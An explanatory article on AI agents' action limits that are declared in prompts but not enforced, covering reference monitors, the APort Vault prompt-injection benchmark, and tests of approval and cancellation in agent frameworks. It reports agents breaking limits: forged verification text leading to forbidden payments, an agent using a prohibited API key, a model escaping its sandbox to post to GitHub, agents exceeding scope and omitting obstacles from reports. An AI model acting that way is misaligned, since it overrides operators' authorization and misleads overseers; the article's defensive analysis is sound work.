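# Limits on AI agents' actions that are declared but not enforced where the action happens

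## What is the difference between a declared limit and an enforced one?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to pay refunds, change records or start other programs. The people and companies who operate agents set limits on these actions. A declared limit appears in a prompt, a setting, a contract or a dashboard, whether or not anything checks it. An enforced limit has a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. Both may have the same wording and figure, so an operator who looks only at the configuration often cannot tell which is in place.

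Suppose a shop lets an agent handle complaints and pay at most $100 per refund and $500 per day. Whether either limit holds depends on what happens after the model decides to pay and before the money moves.

### The path of one refund

Suppose a customer writes that a $90 kettle arrived broken, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the refund tool, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because other software has to carry out the request. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." At this step, only the model can prevent the payment, by not writing the request.

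*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) measures how often models attempt a forbidden call separately from how often the call goes through. With a forged record in their context, three OpenAI models attempted a forbidden call in 99.4 to 100 percent of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A check outside the models rejected every such call. That result follows from the check's design, which lets no call through without a valid token, so it does not measure how the check would hold up in a real deployment.

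The harness, which comes next, is the program that runs the model in a loop. It reads any tool call in the model's reply, passes the call on and puts the result into the next message. Because the harness is ordinary code, it can compare $90 with $100, keep a running total or ask an employee for approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its specification page, *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the form of that approval to each application. Some calls never pass through the harness. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually receives a record of a call that has already finished. The harness can only switch such a tool on or off beforehand.

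The refund tool runs on a tool server, which holds the credential, a secret key that the payment company accepts as proof that a request comes from the shop. The server can also refuse a request. Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but each server's developer still has to write those checks. The specification also recommends that applications return execution errors to the model so that it can adjust its request and retry. A refused refund of $120 may therefore come back as two requests for $60, both within the $100 limit.

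Finally, the payment company receives the request, checks the credential and any rules of its own, lowers the shop's balance and pays the customer $90. After that nobody can refuse the refund, and the shop can only ask for the money back. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, treats an effect on an outside party as irreversible from the moment it leaves. The execution path is the chain from the model's output to the changed balance, and the point of action is the last place on that path where something can still refuse the action. Here that is the payment company's system or, if that system applies no daily limit, the shop's own tool server just before it sends the request.

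Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, make the same distinction in less detail. They call the gap between the model's decision and the event the execution boundary, and they hold that limits can be enforced only there. In their trials with data from trade documents, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt stated the duty to protect them, and in none of 105 when software applied the duty to the tool call. The design of the trials seems to explain part of this difference, since a duty stated in a prompt can hardly take effect before the data has reached the model.

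### What a limit bounds

A limit can bound an amount, a number of actions, a rate, a duration or a scope, meaning the accounts, files or tools that the agent may touch. For enforcement, what a limit bounds matters less than whether a single call can break it. The $100 maximum is a per-call limit, so checking it requires only the request and the maximum. The $500 maximum is a cumulative limit, so checking it also requires a complete record of earlier refunds. For example, six refunds of $90 are each under $100, but the sixth brings the total to $540.

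Limits on number and rate are nearly always cumulative. Both require a count of earlier actions, and a rate limit also requires their times. A rate limit is a poor substitute for a limit on the total, since three $100 refunds a minute add up to $432,000 in a day. A call can meet a duration limit when it starts and break it while it runs, so enforcing that limit requires a clock and a way to stop work in progress.

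Scope usually concerns a single call, but a scope check is only as reliable as the list it consults. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents' tool calls, gives an example in which the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly but gets the wrong address because the directory has been compromised.

Roots in MCP are a documented example of a scope limit that nobody claims to enforce. They are directories that an application lists to show where a tool server should work. Model Context Protocol describes roots as guidance and states that the protocol does not keep servers inside them because, as it explains elsewhere, servers run code that the application cannot control. Applications typically show roots in a workspace or project setting, where a user could easily mistake them for an enforced limit. According to the July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers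 have deprecated roots, but they will keep working for at least twelve months.

### One daily limit in six places

The shop can write "$500 per day" at almost any point along the path, and outside it as well.

| Where the limit sits | What a check there can take into account | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation, as far as the model has it in context | Any request that the model writes anyway |
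| Harness | Every call that this harness dispatches | Other harnesses, employees, and programs that the agent starts |
| Refund tool | Every request to this tool, from any agent | A second tool or script with the same credential |
| Gateway (a separate service through which calls must pass) | All calls that take this route, across agents and tools | Anything that holds a credential and has another network route |
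| Payment account | Every refund from the account, whatever its origin | Refunds from another account, and anyone who can change the account's settings |
| Billing dashboard | Refunds that have already happened | Every refund, because a dashboard cannot refuse one |

A check at the payment account covers more refunds than one in the harness, but has less information about each. The harness has the customer's complaint and the agent's reply, while the payment company has only an amount, a card and a key. If the agent and the employees share one key, the payment company cannot tell their refunds apart, so a $500 cap on the account will apply to the employees too.

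*Kairos* points out that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls can observe only the actions an agent declares. This gap matters more as agents get more general tools. If an agent may run commands, a command can start a program that contacts the payment company directly, and the harness records only a request to run a command. The *Kairos* monitor instead sits at the input and output of the host machine, where every event in either direction invokes it. Its coverage is complete only if the isolation around the agent leaves no other channel open.

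A tool server has a different problem: it cannot relate one call to the next by itself. Since the July release, MCP has had no sessions, and any request can reach any copy of a server. A server that needs to remember something gives the model an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back with later calls. This works for a shopping basket but not for a spending total, because a model that requested a new handle would start again from zero. Model Context Protocol warns that for authenticated servers a handle is only a name, and that the server should check the caller's authorization against it on every call. The shop's total should be stored under the authenticated caller or the account, in a store that all copies of the server share.

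The same release also put the method and the tool's name in the headers of a web request, so a gateway can route and meter calls without opening the message, according to Model Context Protocol. The gateway can then count refunds but cannot add up their amounts, because each amount stays in the body unless the tool's author marks it for copying into a header. The specification allows this for integers but not for its general number type, so the author has to express the amount in whole cents or as text. A gateway can also read the body, but that takes more work.

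### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard for judging such checks is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel advising the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. The panel's central idea was the reference monitor. This mechanism compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

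The panel checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, it must also be small, and Anderson concludes that its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions are too many.

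The same argument applies to refunds. If the shop's nightly script can pay customers without passing the check, the script is part of the enforcement mechanism, and somebody must protect and test it to the same standard. A limit that exists only in the prompt is weaker still because it makes the model the monitor, even though customers write part of what the model reads and nobody can test its behaviour completely.

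Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, generalized the requirement of constant invocation into the principle of complete mediation, which requires an authority check on every access to every object. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A shop might well find unchecked refunds in those phases, such as refunds from a job that repeats failed payments after an outage. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and skepticism about reusing the results of earlier checks. That skepticism is justified for a cumulative limit, because each payment makes the last result out of date, and two refunds that run at once can both rely on it (a check-then-act race). Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute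 rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely.

*Agenra* applies the scheme to agents. Its monitor remembers earlier calls, and its core consists of functions with mathematical proofs. Every attempt the monitor admits counts against the quota, even if nobody learns whether the tool succeeded. This is a cruder version of the reservation and settlement that budget systems use. However, *Agenra* assumes complete mediation, meaning that all relevant messages, writes and delegations pass through the monitor. Whoever deploys it has to make that true, and the proofs do not cover a refund that bypasses the monitor.

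### Four ways for a declared limit to fail

The shop's $500 limit may be only text, as when it appears in the prompt but not in any code. The shop may also check the total too late. A dashboard that adds up refunds after customers have the money can at most lead someone to act before the next refund. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed recording breaches instead of preventing them, and noted that computer systems rarely relied on this because discovery was hard to guarantee. Excess refunds may be easy enough to discover, but discovering them doesn't recover the money.

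A check can also fail because it examines each call alone when the limit applies to all the calls together. Lee and Lee concede that their own design has this problem, since its evaluator keeps no history and so cannot detect a plan spread across several calls. They leave open the threat that an agent will reach a forbidden outcome through permitted steps, and think this threat probably matters most.

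Finally, a check may work perfectly but not cover every route. Lee and Lee tested a constraint that kept named fields from the model, but values outside those fields got through in all seven cases they tried. They also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an evaluation environment without direct internet access. The route began at a software mirror that the agents had permission to use. On their reading, the agents were limited by the boundary OpenAI could enforce, which was wider than the one it intended.

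None of these failures requires the agent to intend them. For enforcement, evading a limit means getting past it for any reason. A harness may lose its connection and send the $90 request again. A customer may talk the model into a sixth refund, or the model may split $120 in two because that finishes the task. In every case the payment company receives ordinary refund requests, and it can refuse them by checking the total, without knowing the agent's motives.

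How strong a check must be depends on whether it has to prevent accidents or attacks. Anderson found that the controls of his day existed to contain accidents or errors, because their designers had not expected anyone to attack. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that such features may stop most accidents, but thought it a mistake to claim that they provide any security. An agent that reads customers' messages needs a check that can withstand attacks, even if the agent would not otherwise overspend, because a customer can send a message asking it to.

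## Does telling a model its limit keep it within the limit?

The shop can write in its agent's prompt that no refund may exceed $100. A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token from all the text in its context. The limit is part of that text, so it makes a call for a $120 refund less likely, often much less likely. But the customer's complaint and the agent's task are in the same context, and they can raise the probability again. Whatever the prompt says, the model can still produce a call for $120.

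Testing cannot give the shop a limit on how often the model will break the rule that holds in every context, because a measured rate applies only to contexts similar to those tested, and a customer can write messages designed to make the model break it. Setting the model to choose the most probable token every time would make replies more repeatable, but the shop still could not try every message that a customer might send. A check in the refund tool avoids this problem because it reads only the amount, so it refuses $120 whatever the conversation was about.

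The $500 daily limit is even harder to enforce with a prompt, because some of the day's earlier refunds may have come from other conversations or agents.

A more specific prompt helps. Lee and Lee cite a study of MCP in which agents made unauthorized tool calls at rates of 48.5 to 68.5 percent when only a prompt restrained them. The rates fell to 4.0 to 37.0 percent when the prompt also listed the permitted tools, and to zero when a proxy withheld the forbidden tools from the model. They also cite the report on the Hugging Face incident, which found that OpenAI's production harness and system prompt can cut the measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That reduction is worth having, but operators can't infer from it how severe the remaining cases could be.

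### The APort Vault benchmark

Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, compared the results of the same attacks with and without a check between the model's tool call and the payment. The attacks came from a public contest that Uchibeke's company ran between March and August 2026. Competing for $6,500 in prizes, participants tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money to a forbidden recipient. They produced 4,371 usable attacks in 1,128 sessions, nearly all in one week of March.

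Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight laboratories, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each attack ran in two forms, one with only the attacker's last message and one with the full sequence of messages. In one condition, the bank received every transfer the model requested. In the other, a deterministic check (one that always gives the same answer to the same call) compared each transfer with a written policy and blocked any that the policy did not permit. Both conditions used the same prompt, model settings and tool. Of 244,776 planned evaluations, 225,964 were completed.

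The contest had five levels, each with its own policy and its own attacks.

| Level | Permitted recipients | Maximum payment | Evaluations with a payment request, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | $50,000 | 2,127 of 19,594 (10.9%) |
| 2 | Three | $2,500 | 773 of 25,901 (3.0%) |
| 3 | One | $500, plus a daily cap | 13 of 15,969 (0.1%) |
| 4 | One | $1,000, plus further caps and an audit code | 27,757 of 34,972 (79.4%) |
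| 5 | None | No payments | 5,640 of 22,320 (25.3%) |

Nobody replayed a Level 2 attack at Level 4, so the differences between rows mix the effect of the policy with that of the attacks. At Level 4, the prompt instructs the agent to process transfers that have a valid audit code, an approved recipient and an amount within the limit, and the transaction history shows earlier payments to the approved address. Most attacks therefore led to a payment that the policy allows, which explains why the figure at that level is as high as 79.4 percent. Across Levels 2 to 4, 99.4 percent of requests named a permitted recipient. For this reason, Uchibeke counts a violation at these levels only when a payment to a forbidden recipient succeeds.

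With the model alone, violations occurred in 140 of 76,842 evaluations at Levels 2 to 4. With the check, they occurred in 0 of 69,297. The second total is smaller because some runs are missing, so a fairer comparison uses the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay form that ran in both conditions, which produced 105 violations without the check and none with it. The models requested payments about equally often in the two conditions (25,362 and 25,420 times), and 25,370 evaluations with the check contained a successful payment, so the check didn't prevent violations by blocking every payment. It refused 187 of the 25,640 calls it examined, 148 of them for a forbidden recipient.

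A count of zero is still compatible with a small true rate. If each trial produces a violation with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. Uchibeke takes *n* to be the 790 sessions rather than the 69,297 evaluations they produced, because the evaluations are not independent. One person usually wrote several similar attacks, and each attack ran on many models. The bound is therefore 3/790, or 0.38 percent, whereas counting evaluations would give 0.0043 percent. If future sessions resemble these, at most about four in a thousand should contain a violation with the check in place. With the model alone, 24 of the 790 sessions (3.0 percent) contained one.

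Most of the 140 violations occurred after attackers wrote text into their own messages that looked like the output of a verification tool and appeared to confirm the payee. When the models received the full message sequence, this technique produced 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 evaluations and affected seven of the 14 models. The forged records in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* worked far more often, on fewer models and in a different set-up. The forgery did not affect the check in APort Vault because the check compares the recipient with the list and does not read the conversation.

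Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments, but Uchibeke argues that this does not show they can resist attacks, because they also requested payments often, and whether a request named a permitted recipient depended on the attack and the list of permitted recipients. A shop that switched models would probably stop a known attack without gaining general protection, since no attack at these levels worked on more than five of the 14. Uchibeke's argument seems right, though the statistics alone do not establish it. The five models faced essentially the same sessions as the check and also recorded zero, so the rule of three gives each a similar upper bound on its rate of forbidden payments. The check deserves more trust because anyone can read its rule and see that no message changes the result.

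At Levels 2 to 4, the study counts payments to forbidden recipients but not payments that exceed the maximum amount. A $2,000 payment to the approved recipient under a $500 maximum would not appear among the 140. With the check in place, the policy refused 13 calls for breaking a limit and 17 for an invalid amount, but Uchibeke gives no matching count for the model alone. The benchmark therefore does not show how often a model with "$500" in its prompt pays more.

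The bank and its single payment tool are also simulated, and every request came from an attack, so the results don't estimate how often the check would refuse honest customers. At Level 4, the tested check was stricter than the company's published policy. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. The outcomes come from a record of executed calls, and Uchibeke released the data and scoring code. Others can therefore recompute the main counts, but recomputing them would not remove the company's influence on the choice of levels and prompts.

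### A guard that exists only in the prompt

At Level 5 the policy permits no payments, but the prompt instructs the model to call the transfer tool and adds that a guard will intercept the call. The model-alone condition had no guard, and 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations (24 percent) contained a successful payment. With the check in place, the models made 9,385 transfer calls in 20,109 evaluations, and the check refused every one.

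Uchibeke rightly keeps these results separate from the others. The models did what the prompt asked, often on the first message, and sent money to the bank's own mailboxes in 3,683 of the 5,362 evaluations with payments. It is also unsurprising that no payments went through when the check was in place, since a policy without a payment capability refuses all payments.

Even so, a shop could easily end up in the same position. An employee might write in the prompt that the agent can submit whatever amount the customer requests, because the refund system rejects anything over $100. That instruction is reasonable while the system works this way. If a developer later adds a second refund tool without the check, the same instruction encourages the agent to overpay. Declaring a limit can then be worse than leaving it out, because it gives the model a reason to be less careful.

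In about three quarters of the Level 5 evaluations in the model-alone condition, the model made no payment request, although the prompt instructed it to make one. Some attackers' messages may have asked for something else. Still, telling a model to do something seems to leave the outcome uncertain, just as telling it not to does.

### A small rate over a thousand attempts

The model-alone rate of 140 in 76,842 is about 0.18 percent, which may sound low enough for a shop to accept. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a thousand attempts:

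1 − (1 − 0.00182)^1000 ≈ 0.84

The shop would have an 84 percent chance of at least one forbidden payment, and the chance would pass 50 percent after about 380 attempts.

However, the attempts in APort Vault were far from independent. One session produced 67 of the 140 violations, two sessions produced half, and ten produced 90 percent. A participant who found a working approach used it repeatedly, and the replays repeated each attack across models.

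A rough correction is to treat whole sessions as the independent units. The average session has 97 evaluations, so a thousand evaluations is about ten sessions, and 3.0 percent of sessions contained a violation. The chance of a violation in at least one of ten average sessions is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.0304)^10, or about 27 percent. The expected number of violations is about 1.8 per thousand evaluations under both assumptions, but with clustering within sessions, the shop will more often see none, and when it does see one, it should expect several more from the same customer.

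This clustering makes a quiet month poor evidence that the prompt works, because perhaps no customer with a way around it has written in yet. It is also a problem for a cumulative limit, because a customer who can repeat one wrongful refund can use up the whole daily total.

Neither 84 nor 27 percent is a forecast for a real shop. Most customers are not attackers, which lowers the risk. But a determined attacker can adapt to the agent's replies, whereas Uchibeke's replays used fixed messages.

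### Exceeding instructions without an attacker

Models also break stated limits when nobody is trying to make them. Improvado, a marketing-data software company, describes such a case in an undated blog post. Its staff were testing agents on simulated customer-service tasks, using models covered by an existing subscription, so extra runs should have cost nothing. A line in the system prompt prohibited the agent from using a certain API key, a credential that incurred a charge for every call. Overnight, an agent that could not complete its run by the intended route found the key in a local configuration file and rewrote the simulation code to reach the same models with the key. That night cost $1,768, and five benchmark runs together cost $4,167.

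The forbidden key had no spending cap, 161 scripts shared it, and no alert reported the unusual charges. After Improvado removed the key from the file, daily spending on it fell from about $278 to under $2. Improvado sells a product with enforced limits, and it does not name the model or report how often the instruction held. Its account does show how breaking a limit on scope can lose money. The prompt set no spending limit, and only a request not to use the key protected the balance.

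In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports the same kind of behaviour in one of its own models. During limited internal use, OpenAI gave a model built for very long tasks a public benchmark on training a small language model quickly. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, should have blocked the submission, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and got through. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it.

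The model clearly followed other text in its context over a stated limit, but the two instructions conflicted, so it is less clear that it disobeyed. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox blocked it. Their operators could have credited the instruction or the sandbox for preventing the submission, but part of the reason was that the models stopped trying.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An instruction at the start of a prompt may therefore have less effect after many hours than in a short test. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to retain instructions and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only some that OpenAI judged low-severity. In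 one missed case, the model connected to other machines in its owner's area and tried unsuccessfully to reach colleagues' machines, without a good reason for either.

Training can make a model less likely than its predecessor to exceed its limits, but the next model can lose that gain. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The violation rate that a perfect score can rule out depends on the number of trials, and a hundred independent runs without a violation would still leave a true rate of 3 percent plausible.

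Later in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports that the model had pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and had sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

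The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This fits the GitHub submission, where a persistent model produced both a useful result and an unauthorized upload. The press accounts give no violation rates for GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with the earlier figures of 48 and 0 percent.

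OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. A shop that relies on a limit in the prompt would have to retest the limit with each new model, and should take the refund total from the payment records rather than from the agent's summary.

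### Telling the agent its limit or hiding it

If something outside the model enforces the limit, the operator can still choose whether to tell the model about it. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, argues in *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits* for hiding the limit completely. It expects a model told it can spend £50,000 a day to treat that figure as a budget to use up, and to split a refused £600 charge into two of £300. It also says customers can coax the figure out of the agent, attackers can argue a model out of a rule in its prompt, and developers can change a limit in the agent's code without anyone noticing.

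The last two points are reasons to enforce the limit outside the agent, not to keep it secret. If a gateway refuses every charge above £500, an attacker who persuades the model to ignore that limit still can't get a larger charge through.

An agent can get around a per-call limit by splitting a large charge into smaller ones, and keeping the limit secret does little to prevent this. PolicyLayer's proposed refusal message states that the charge exceeds the "per-call policy", which already suggests trying a smaller charge. If the gateway refuses £600 and accepts £300, an agent could find the limit to within £10 in about five more attempts, and each accepted attempt would be a real charge. A cumulative limit caps the total an agent can charge by splitting, whether or not the model has been told the per-call limit.

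PolicyLayer reports no experiment to support its prediction about budgets. APort Vault offers some evidence on retries. At Level 5, the 4,960 evaluations with payment requests behind the check contained 9,385 refused calls, so models frequently tried again after a refusal. But the Level 5 prompt told them to call the tool, and Uchibeke did not test whether a more informative refusal would reduce retries.

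Telling the agent its limit lets it plan. Without the $100 maximum in its context, the shop's agent may promise a customer $120 and then have to withdraw the offer. A research agent that doesn't know its budget is $50 may start an $80 job, and the check will stop the job after the money is spent but before there is a result. If the operator had stated the budget, the agent could have chosen a cheaper method or asked for more money at the start.

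Some evidence also suggests that stating limits reduces violations. In the MCP study that Lee and Lee cite, agents made fewer unauthorized calls when the prompt listed the permitted tools. In APort Vault, where the Level 4 prompt states the conditions for a transfer, only 25 of 34,972 model-alone evaluations contained a forbidden payment. However, there was no version of the prompt without those conditions for comparison. Fewer forbidden calls would also help the operator, because a refused call would then be rare enough to investigate.

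Neither PolicyLayer nor Uchibeke compared an agent that was told its limit with one that wasn't, behind the same check, so the decision to tell the agent has to rest on reasoning rather than test results. If the check on total spending works, telling the agent its limit cannot push spending above it. Telling the agent might raise spending below the limit, if PolicyLayer is right that models use what they have. The operator could test this by comparing costs with and without the figure in the prompt.

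The shop should probably tell its agent the limits that define the job, such as the largest refund it may offer and the accounts it may use. The shop has better reason to withhold a figure that customers could exploit. For example, if an employee reviews every refund above $80, a customer who gets that number out of the agent can claim $79 to avoid review.

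## Do the stop, approval and call-limit settings of agent frameworks hold?

If an employee has to review every refund above $80, some program must hold the refund until the employee answers. Many developers leave this to an agent framework, a library of ready-made code for building a harness. Frameworks offer settings that pause a run for approval, cancel it, end it at a deadline or limit its number of steps. Customers can't persuade the agent to ignore these settings, as they can with a prompt, but whether the settings stop a particular refund depends on the framework's scheduler, which decides what runs when.

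Suppose the model answers a complaint with two tool calls in one reply: a $90 refund and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The refund needs an employee's approval, but the email does not. Schedulers commonly run such calls in parallel, each on its own branch, and waiting for approval suspends only the refund's branch. The email therefore goes out while the employee is still reading the request, and it can't be recalled if the employee rejects the refund.

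### Tests of six frameworks

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested how six open-source frameworks behave in such cases. The test programs involved no language model. Each contained one control setting and an action that wrote an entry in a log, so Khan could see when the action happened and how often. Khan fixed in advance what would count as a violation:

- An action happens while the run is waiting for approval, so a rejection comes too late to prevent it.
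- An action that came before the approval happens again when the run resumes.
- An action happens after the caller has learned that the run was cancelled or timed out.

An action happens, as meant here, once the tool can no longer undo it, for example when it submits an email for delivery. A tool that merely keeps computing after a cancellation does not break the rule.

| Framework | Action beside a pending approval goes ahead | Earlier action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
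|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, with a deadline set outside the framework |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
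| CrewAI | Has no approval before execution | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | Lands after the deadline but before the error |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let a parallel action go ahead while the approval is pending. LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph, so these are four separate designs. LangGraph runs its branches in rounds, LlamaIndex reacts to events, Microsoft's framework sends messages to several components at once, and the OpenAI Agents SDK runs the tool calls of one model reply together. In each design, the approval suspends only its own branch, and the scheduler keeps running the others. Khan leaves open whether the designers made this choice independently or whether the concurrency features of Python and JavaScript led them to it.

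Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step, to find out which actions run while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own branch. In a separate test, the length of the pause made no difference, because the action finishes before anyone can reject it.

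The finding is considerably narrower because 363 actions did wait. Khan describes an operator who requires approval before a refund and expects the refund to wait. In LangGraph it does, provided the approval step comes before the refund on the same branch. The risk is to operators who expect a single approval to pause the whole run, or who require approval for one of two consequential actions and forget the other.

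The phrase "pause graph execution", which Khan quotes from LangGraph's documentation, sounds as if it means the whole run, so users could easily expect everything to stop. In a forum thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a contributor tells users that a run has no partial interrupt. Khan calls the problem a mismatch between what the settings imply and what they do, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs.

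### Repeats, cancellations and timeouts

The repeats happen because LangGraph saves a paused run's state, waits for the answer and then runs the current node (one unit of the workflow) again from its first line. If the node issued a refund before pausing for approval of something else, it issues the refund again. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid this by keeping the results of completed work.

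Whether a tool can be cancelled depends on how the developer wrote it. Python can interrupt a tool written for its concurrency system, but only at the points where the tool waits. Many tools are instead ordinary functions that block until they finish, and frameworks run these on a separate worker thread that Python cannot safely stop. The caller is told that the run is over, but the thread continues and can still send a refund, for example. In JavaScript, even tools written for concurrency kept running, because a program cannot interrupt a promise, the language's object for unfinished work. An operator who sees a "cancel" button cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

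The frameworks differ most on timeouts. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. That is probably the best a framework can do with a limit it cannot enforce, because the developer learns of the problem before the agent handles any money.

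Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a durable-execution engine of the kind some developers would switch to in response. Such engines record each completed action so that work can resume after a crash. Temporal did not repeat actions on resume, but an action in a branch parallel to a pending approval still went ahead, and actions still took effect after timeouts and some cancellations. Khan does not count these results against Temporal, because it documents its cancellation as cooperative and does not suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others.

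### How often models trigger the problem

The tests show what the frameworks permit, but a failure in practice also requires a model to request a consequential action alongside another call. Khan tested four models for this on three tasks, with 100 runs per task, and passed each reply to a real LangGraph workflow.

| Model | Runs in which the action landed during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
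| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

In every run where the model made such a combined request, the action was carried out. This was almost certain in advance, because the test workflow puts the consequential action on a branch beside the approval step, where the earlier tests had shown that it would run. How often the models combined the calls is more informative, but the three tasks favoured combination. Over a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o combined the calls in 14 percent of the runs where it made the consequential call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent.

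Khan also tried tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service conversations written by others. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call also contained a lookup. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 such replies contained two or more consequential calls, and none of Claude's did. But when Khan chose tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Whether a model requests several consequential actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on any tendency of the model to avoid doing so. Refunding a customer and emailing them is another task with two independent actions, and the reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks require at least two consequential actions.

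An attacker can also cause this combination. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Khan did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the rates for current models are unknown.

Khan found thirteen direct bug reports in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work repeated when a run resumed, two concern work that continued after it was cancelled, and five concern LangGraph's handling of several pending approvals. None describes the fault behind the paper's main result, in which one action goes ahead while somebody is deciding whether to approve another. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, but for now there is better evidence from real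 use for repeated work and failed cancellations than for this fault.

### A gate between the tool and its effect

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything irreversible, it sends SoundGate the identifier of the run and an idempotency key, an identifier that marks repeated requests for the same action. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

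1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an action with this key in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a human has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The scheduler can still start the refund tool too early, twice or after a cancellation. But the tool now stops just before it contacts the payment company and waits for a release. Lookups and other harmless work don't need a release, so they continue while a refund awaits approval.

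A framework could fix this internally. Khan argues that if branches run in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch, the framework must make all consequential actions in the step wait, let some of them go ahead despite the pause, or check each action immediately before it takes effect. That last check can run inside or outside the framework. Khan chose an outside gate because one gate can serve several frameworks and does not depend on each maintainer keeping a fix in the next release.

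With the gate in place, Khan's tests produced no violations on any of the six frameworks, and no action took effect in the 1,200 live runs. Those runs all ended in a rejection, so a gate that refused everything would also have scored zero. But in 20 τ-bench conversations where the operator approved everything, SoundGate released all 20 requested changes and added about a thousandth of a second to each. The task outcome differed from the ungated run in eight conversations, and the gated run did better in three of them. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. That is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on task success.

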